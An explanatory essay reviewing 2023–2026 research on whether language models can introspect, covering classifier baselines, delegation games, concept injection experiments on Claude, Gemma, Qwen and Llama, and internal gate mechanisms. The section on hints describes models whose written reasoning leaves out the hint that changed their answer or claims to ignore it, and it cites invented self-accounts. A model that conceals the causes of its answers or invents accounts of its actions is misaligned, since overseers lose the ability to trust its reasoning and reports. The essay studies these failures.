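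A simple classifier can also serve as the outside observer. In some earlier studies, researchers divided sentences into two groups by the internal activity they produced in a model. They showed the model examples from each group and asked it to classify new sentences. Its success seemed to show that it could detect its own activity. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained a classifier that had access only to the words in each sentence, and it did at least as well as the model. When they used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell to about what it could have got by always choosing the larger group.

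They found much the same on a task with three categories, based on how strongly a model favoured a fact it had learned over a false statement in the prompt. However, the classifier learned from a pool of 450 examples, while the models had seen only 30. Its success shows that the words contained enough information to do the task, but not that the models used that information. So neither the earlier studies nor the new results establish whether models have privileged access.

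Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access wouldn't be enough for introspection in the strong sense. A model relies on its own internal activity when it classifies a film review as angry, but this isn't usually called introspection. In their view, the model must also represent something about its own states, and accuracy alone can't show that it does. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise calls for evidence about the mechanism that produces a report.

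Some studies have no outside observer. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report on their internal signals. It acknowledges that its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without such training, and suggests training a different model to predict the first model's responses. Comșa and Shanahan's temperature example also had no outside observer until Song, Lederman and colleagues added one.

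### Answering or passing

Another way to avoid imitation is to study what a model chooses to do instead of what it writes about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts experiments in which animals can skip a trial when they are unsure.

In his Delegate Game, a model first answers several hundred difficult questions. It then sees questions from the same set again and can either answer each one or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The team aims to answer as many correctly as possible, so the model should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong.

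A model could also do well by passing on questions that would be hard for anyone, so Ackerman adjusted for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. After this adjustment, the correlation between a model's original accuracy and its decision to answer was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. If a model originally got half the questions right and then chose to answer half of the full set, a simple correlation of 0.3 would mean that it chose to answer 65% of the questions it had got right and 35% of those it had got wrong.

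That figure depends partly on how well a model's uncertainty reflects its mistakes. When Ackerman instead compared models' decisions with the uncertainty in their original answer probabilities, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Some models rarely passed even when their teammate had answered everything correctly, so their choices may understate what they could detect. People's bets can also hide information about their confidence when they are reluctant to use one of the options.

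The adjustments can remove only the signs of difficulty that Ackerman thought to measure. A stricter test would have another model, preferably a near-copy, guess which questions the first one would get wrong.

In his Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. For comparison, he sometimes said only that the earlier answer had been lost. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, though the effect was modest. None of the other explanations he tested could account for the results of OpenAI's GPT models. As in Binder and colleagues' experiments, a model might work out which answer to avoid by simulating its own answer. Newer models generally did better in both games, and the newest ones he tested came out in August 2025, so his figures may underestimate what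 current models can do.

### When written reasoning leaves out a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning is also a self-report if readers take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. It is more like thinking aloud than explaining afterwards, but it can also help produce the answer, because the model calculates each new word from everything it has written so far. A written step can therefore be a cause of the answer, but the written reasoning may leave out other causes.

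Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer. They ask a question with and without the hint, see whether the answer changes to the one suggested, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues hinted at option A by giving models sample questions whose right answer was always A. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length, using hints such as a note saying which answer a professor favoured. They found that when these models used a hint, their written reasoning usually didn't mention it.

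The rate at which a model acknowledges a hint depends on which switched answers researchers count. Suppose 200 answers switch to the suggested option after researchers add a hint, but 40 would have switched anyway if they had asked again without it. The hint then caused about 160 of the switches. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint for 48 of the 200, the rate is 24% of all switches, but it could be as high as 30% of those the hint caused.

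Nisbett and Wilson also couldn't tell which of the students who said "Tide" had been influenced by the word pairs. Researchers can do better with a model, because they can run it on the same question many times without it remembering earlier attempts. If it chooses B in 5 of 100 runs without a hint and 90 of 100 with one, the hint is responsible for about 85 of those 90 answers. Researchers can then check whether the model's reasoning in those 90 runs mentions the hint, since the hint very probably influenced any given one of them.

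A model may mention a hint without acknowledging that the hint influenced its answer. For example, it might write that a professor favours B, claim to ignore this, and then choose B anyway. Researchers also designed the hints in these experiments to influence the answer, so the results don't show how often ordinary reasoning leaves out something important. Written intermediate steps are more likely to show how a model got its answer when it can't solve the problem without them.

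Leaving out a cause is different from inventing one. When reasoning doesn't mention a hint, what it does say may still be true, while Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud describes something that never happened. An account can also do both, as when the split-brain patient P.S. left out the snow scene, which he couldn't report, and said that the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

The two failures also need different tests. Researchers can find an omission by changing something the model hasn't mentioned and seeing whether the answer changes. To find an invention, they have to check something the model has mentioned. If it claims to have checked a sum with a calculator, a record of its tool use will show whether it did. If it claims that a particular step led to its answer, researchers can alter the step and have the model continue from there. An unchanged answer suggests the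 step wasn't necessary, though the model may have had another way to reach the same result.

An incomplete account can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models' explanations help other models predict their behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than those of outside models that had seen only its inputs and outputs, even when the outside models were more capable. Some of this advantage may come from written reasoning that only the model itself had seen, but Gemma 3 models, which don't write out such reasoning, also had an advantage. The outside models came from different families, so a near-copy of the model might have explained its behaviour equally well.

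Researchers at the leading developers have generally said that written reasoning is worth monitoring but isn't a complete record of how a model reached its answer. As with patients who admit or deny memory loss, a model's acknowledgement that a hint influenced its answer is more informative than its failure to mention the hint, as long as such acknowledgements are rare when the hint made no difference.

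## Changing a model's internal state and asking what it notices

Anyone who reads the same text as the model can see a planted hint. Researchers can instead change the model's internal activity without changing the text, then ask the model whether it notices anything. In this method, called *concept injection*, the experimenters know what they put in, so they can check the model's report against it. Studies of people's inner experience lack such an outside measure.

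### How to inject a concept

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. The list has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To inject "bread", he gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before it replies. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average, which removes what all such requests have in common:

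$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}.$$

The result is a *concept vector*, a list of numbers that roughly stands for bread. In a new conversation, he adds a multiple of it to the activations *h* at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}},$$

where *α* is the strength of the injection. The model has already read that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials. The question is whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On control trials, the researcher injects nothing.

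The question is the same whether or not a concept has been injected, so an outsider who read only the question could only guess. A model that does better than chance has information the outsider lacks. But the model's own reply can reveal the injection, because a strong enough "bread" vector makes the model talk about bread. Lindsey therefore counts a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions the concept.

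He proposes four criteria for introspective awareness:

- *Accuracy*: the model's description of its state is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that has learned to call itself a language model is accurate about this, but would say it without checking.
- *Internality*: the state affects the description from inside, and not through text the model has already written. The Gemini model that worked out its temperature from its own recent responses fails this test.
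- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers something about its state before reporting it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and add "love" only because that word is now the likeliest.

Asking the model whether there is an injected thought makes the last problem less likely, since pushing it towards the word "bread" doesn't also push it towards the word "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence that the fourth criterion is met, but says he hasn't demonstrated it.

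### How often Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine released Claude models that Lindsey tested. Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Choosing the best settings after seeing the results probably inflates this figure a little. In 100 control trials, the released models never claimed to detect anything.

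As with patients who admit or deny a deficit, a "yes" from such a model is much more informative than a "no". If half of the trials have an injection, and the model says "yes" on 20% of those and never on the others, then every "yes" is right, but a "no" lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

The model usually fails to detect weak injections, and strong ones dominate its answers. With a strong injection of "dust", it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. At intermediate strengths, it sometimes denied an injection that was plainly affecting it. After an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

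Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people explained a choice of photograph they hadn't made. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of the conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. If he also injected the "bread" vector into its activations from before that point, Claude tended to accept the word as its own. Claude was apparently comparing the word with its earlier internal activity, a kind of check most people didn't make with the photographs, but altering that activity could make the check fail.

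### Saying yes to everything

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They injected concepts into a single sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in it. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", its accuracy reached 97.3%. But the same injections made "yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so the high accuracy did not reflect detection.

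Lindsey had run a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in wrong "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran stricter checks on two much larger models that anyone can download and alter, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They too found little general bias towards "yes". But when they asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection, at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. Even at one of the settings where it distinguished itself from the other model, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so part of its raw detection rate, though not all of it, still needs explaining.

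A forced choice avoids the problem, because a general push towards "yes" can't help a model choose between sentences. Hahami and colleagues showed the small Llama model ten sentences, told it that one contained an injected thought, and asked which. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When two sentences received injections of different strengths, it picked the stronger up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both results held only for injections in the early layers. For injections in later layers, the model did no better than chance.

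However, as in Peirce and Jastrow's experiment, a forced choice shows only that the model's answers are sensitive to a change. The model might not report noticing the change if it could say it noticed nothing.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something has changed but have no access to what it is. On this view, a model names the right concept only because the injection makes it more likely to say the word. They injected 821 concepts and looked at the wrong guesses. If a model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should be related to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread". But "apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The remaining guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words.

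The wrong guesses alone can't settle the matter. A student who knows some answers and writes "C" for the rest will make mistakes unrelated to the questions, even though her correct answers come from knowledge. Three further experiments address the correct guesses more directly.

In the first, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word itself. This gave the name away and raised correct naming more than it raised detection. In the second, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. In the third, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply and correct ones generally came later, perhaps because the injection takes time to override the model's tendency to say "apple".

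The second experiment is the best evidence, except when the injection was in the earlier layers, where Qwen's detection was best. There, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so continued injection can't explain those correct names. The injection's effects may have persisted after it stopped and kept the word likely. That would fit the theory, but it is hard to distinguish from access to the content.

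Lederman and Mahowald compare their account with Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain themselves.

### Something odd inside, or just something odd

Singh and colleagues think that a model that says it detects an injected thought may be reacting to anything unusual, not specifically to changes in its internal states. To test this, they added trials in which they left the activations alone and put the disturbance in the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

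When the only answers were "thought injection" and "no perturbation", Llama 3.1 70B also reported thought injections in these trials. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance, mostly choosing "thought injection" whatever the researchers had done. Gemma 3 27B mostly chose "no intervention", and Qwen 2.5 72B rarely reported a disturbance of either kind. None of the three models could tell a change in the text from a change in its own activations.

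This is a weakness in the reports, because someone relying on one would not know what kind of problem it referred to. But it doesn't show that the models lack access to their internal states. In the original experiment the text is the same on every trial, so the model must be reacting to something inside itself. An instruction to be obsessed with bread presumably changes the model's activations too, perhaps much as an injection does. And a model could have passed the new test without introspection, by noticing that the prompt told it to be obsessed. Its failure to do so may reflect how it uses the text as much as how it monitors itself.

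Claude did better on a related task. Lindsey injected a concept while Claude read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to copy the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models did well above chance, so they could to some extent distinguish the injected concept from the text. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

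Part of the disagreement is about the word "introspection". Singh and colleagues think privileged access isn't enough, and reserve the word for a separate monitoring process with its own circuits and its own ways of failing. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that anomaly detection and introspection are not competing explanations. They count a report as introspective if it depends on an internal anomaly and does more than translate that anomaly into words. Both sides can therefore agree that a model detected a change and still disagree about whether it introspected. They also agree that behaviour alone won't settle this, so several groups have looked for the mechanism.

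### What happens inside the model

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, studied Gemma 3 27B using 500 injected concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They looked for *features*, patterns of activity identified by a second network trained to imitate parts of the model. They describe a two-stage process. Very many *evidence carrier* features, each responding to its own kind of change, react to injections and suppress *gate* features. The gate features push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when there is no injection. When their activity is low enough, the model can say that it detects something.

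The researchers tested this by setting the gates themselves. When they returned the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates as though there had been an injection, without injecting anything, the model claimed to detect one up to 25% of the time. So its report depends on the gates even when they are set for an injection that didn't happen. The researchers also made the model begin by saying that it had detected an injected concept, then measured how often it could name the concept. Returning the gates to normal had much less effect on this rate, which fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. That fits Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detecting and naming are separate.

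The mechanism also does more than push the model towards answering "yes". If a change in activations simply made a "yes" more likely, the opposite change should make it less likely. But Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting and injected the difference between the two in both directions. For 23% of the pairs, the model detected the change both times.

Zou and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this work. The second network only approximates the model, and another language model judged the replies. Their own task needs neither. They inject a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and read the answer from the model's very first output, which must be one of the ten labels or "none". They tested three smaller models with six ways of labelling the tokens:

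| Model | Named the right token when there was an injection | Answered "none" when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages combine very different results. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of clean trials and reported an injection that hadn't happened on the rest. The researchers also used only the 300 concepts each model had located best in earlier trials, so the first column overstates how well the models would do with an ordinary concept. Injecting random vectors of the same size didn't work, which suggests that a large change alone isn't enough.

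Zou and colleagues found two groups of *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Thirty-two *gate heads* influence whether the model reports an injection, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer influence where it reports one. In one experiment, the researchers started from a run with no injection. They copied in the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one token, and the router heads' output from a run with an injection at a different token. Although nothing had been injected in the original run, the models most often named the token from the router heads' run, on 38% to 40% of trials. They named the token from the gate heads' run on 3% to 5%.

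The two studies disagree about the parts involved. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much in Gemma 3 27B. But the models and tasks differ, and saying *where* a change happened may depend more on attention heads than saying whether one happened. Both studies found that one set of parts governs whether the model reports a change and a largely different set governs what it says about it. This is some of what Singh and colleagues asked for. Singh and colleagues still think that Macar and colleagues' results fit a plain anomaly detector, and neither study rules that out, because a plain detector can also have separate parts for detecting and reporting, as a smoke alarm does.

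### Trained to say no

The default "no" comes from training. Before Gemma 3 27B was trained to act as an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, whose developers published versions from several stages of its training, could tell whether there was an injection only after they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

Assistants also learn to refuse some requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this teaches them to deny having thoughts. The researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals. The last two rows of the table assume that half of the trials have an injection.

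| | Original model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes when there is an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Says yes when there is none | 0% | 7.3% |
| Chance of an injection after a "yes" | 100% | 90% |
| Chance of an injection after a "no" | 47% | 28% |

The altered model's denials are better evidence that nothing was injected, but that doesn't mean it detects injections better. Suppose the original model's true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, which would usually look like zero in a test of this kind. Then *d′*, the measure of sensitivity used in confidence experiments, would be about 1.85 for the original model and 1.81 for the altered one. The alteration may only have shifted the model's response criterion, making it more likely to say yes whether or not anything was injected.

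### When the question affects the answer

The prompt also affects how well a model appears to introspect. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, it said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. But only two of the 50 answers given during an injection suggested any awareness of it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave models a document about introspection before testing them. According to Macar and colleagues, such information raised detection in Qwen 32B from 0.3% to 39.9%. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, the document cut accuracy from 75% to 38%.

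*Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numeric self-ratings, reports that changing a model's activations shifts its ratings, but also that asking for a rating disturbs the state the rating is supposed to measure. People have a version of this problem, since asking a nervous passenger how frightened she is may frighten her. The problem is hard to avoid in a model because the question becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything that follows.

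Asking about an earlier word avoids this problem. These models compute their activations for each token only from that token and the ones before it, so a later question can't change them. Geiping (2026) uses such questions in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*. Some models contain many small sub-networks, known as *experts*, and use only a few of them for each token. Geiping asks, for example, which expert a certain layer ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation. The right answer is recorded and doesn't depend on how he words the question. In one of the models he studies, a random guess would be right once in 256 tries.

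He compares such reports with proprioception because an observer can check both. The comparison fits questions about "cat" better than questions about a model's current mood, because nobody can yet check the answers about mood against a record.

### Training for access or for better answers

If models report poorly on themselves, developers could train them to do better, but such training may only teach them to sound more convincing. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train a single vector that is added to Gemma's activations at all times. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. But they think the vector mainly made the model more likely to report what it could already detect, and did little to change the underlying mechanism. They also cite a study by Rivera and Africa in which a trained model detected up to 95.5% of injections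 and named 71.2% of the concepts. Singh and colleagues worry that such training may install a new mechanism for that one task, so a model could detect injections very well and still be unable to report anything else about itself.

Reports are better evidence of access when the model wasn't trained to give them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau trained models to make choices for imaginary characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and little about its price. They randomly drew weights for how much each character cared about five features, and trained the models only on the resulting choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how much each feature mattered. As in the study of people choosing homes, they compared the reported weights with weights fitted to the models'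 choices.

| Stage of training (32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model) | Choices and intended weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. The model learned to choose well long before its reports accurately described how it was choosing. It had no examples of reports to imitate, so a better reporting style can't explain why the reports improved. Two smaller models learned to choose about equally well, but their reports ended up correlating negatively with their choices.

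How accurately the model reports its preferences seems to depend on which layers store them. The 14-billion-parameter version couldn't report its weights when training could change all 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. This may be because the parts of the model that put information into words can use only what is available early enough.

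Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to identify honest reporting without reading the report. They measured which of the trained parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate model would have a higher overlap than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time, which is too uncertain for deciding whether to believe a particular model. All the accurate models started from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so something else about the two stages could explain the difference. The researchers add that an accurate model with little overlap might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports for reasons unrelated to how it chooses.

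Geiping trains models directly on questions with checkable answers, and reports that they can learn to answer several kinds without losing other abilities. He argues that the correct answers must describe the model at that moment in training. Training keeps changing the model, so an answer recorded earlier may no longer be true, and a model trained on outdated answers can learn only to guess them from the text. He also requires a report to change when the state changes, even if the text doesn't. This is a good general test of whether training has improved a model's access to its own state, because a model that has merely learned which expert usually handles "cat" will give the same answer after the state has changed.

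### How far models resemble patients

Some of these failures resemble those of people with brain damage. A patient can be wrong about her paralysis but right about her memory. The small Llama model's "yes" did not indicate whether there had been an injection, yet the model could pick out the sentence that contained one. In both cases, the accuracy of one self-report is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the next.

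Both also make errors that sound sincere. When Claude noticed an injection of "constellations", it described Orion and the Big Dipper as appearing vividly. Lindsey could verify only that it had detected something and named the right concept, and he warns that the rest may be confabulation. The calm ocean answer resembles the case of the patient who says he can wash anything with both hands but then hesitates over a butcher's knife. In each case, behaviour shows an influence that the speaker denies.

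Seneca's blind woman is the closest match to Qwen and its apples. She noticed a change and settled on the most ordinary explanation, that the house was dark.

The comparison fails in other respects. A paralysed patient who says that her arm works is repeating something that was true until her stroke, and a person with Alzheimer's disease may describe her memory as it was ten years ago. Gemma's "no" isn't a report that used to be more accurate, because before its training as an assistant, its answers didn't distinguish cases with an injection from cases without one at all.

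Models also lack the anatomy that makes explanations of anosognosia testable. The gates and the comparator in the Cognitive Awareness Model both help turn a mismatch into a report, but this is a similarity between two diagrams and doesn't show that they are the same mechanism. We can't use findings about damage to the insula or to the brain's premotor loop to work out which layer of Gemma to examine.

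Clinicians also assume that a patient is trying to tell the truth, as Babinski did once he had ruled out pretence, so they can treat her errors as evidence of what she believes. Training shapes a model's answers by rewarding some kinds over others, and removing the direction in its activations that produces refusals can turn many of its denials into admissions. Its "no" may therefore reflect what it learned to say about having thoughts, and calling that answer a lie would assume as much about the model as calling it a sincere mistake.

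Researchers can set a model's internal state, ask it a question, erase every trace of the exchange and ask again with a single change. Lederman and Mahowald ran more than 60,000 injection trials on Qwen in their first experiment. By contrast, neurologists have had to rely on a few patients whose awareness returned temporarily after cold water was put in the ear, and no one can restore a patient's proprioception for one question and remove it for the next.

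But an injection artificially adds a pattern that nothing in the conversation would have produced. This may make it unusually easy to notice, or unusually hard, since injections don't occur in ordinary use. When a model recommends one job applicant over another, the influences on its answer are part of its normal activity and may not look like anomalies. Noticing the injected concept "bread" one time in five therefore doesn't show that a model can say whether an applicant's name affected its recommendation.
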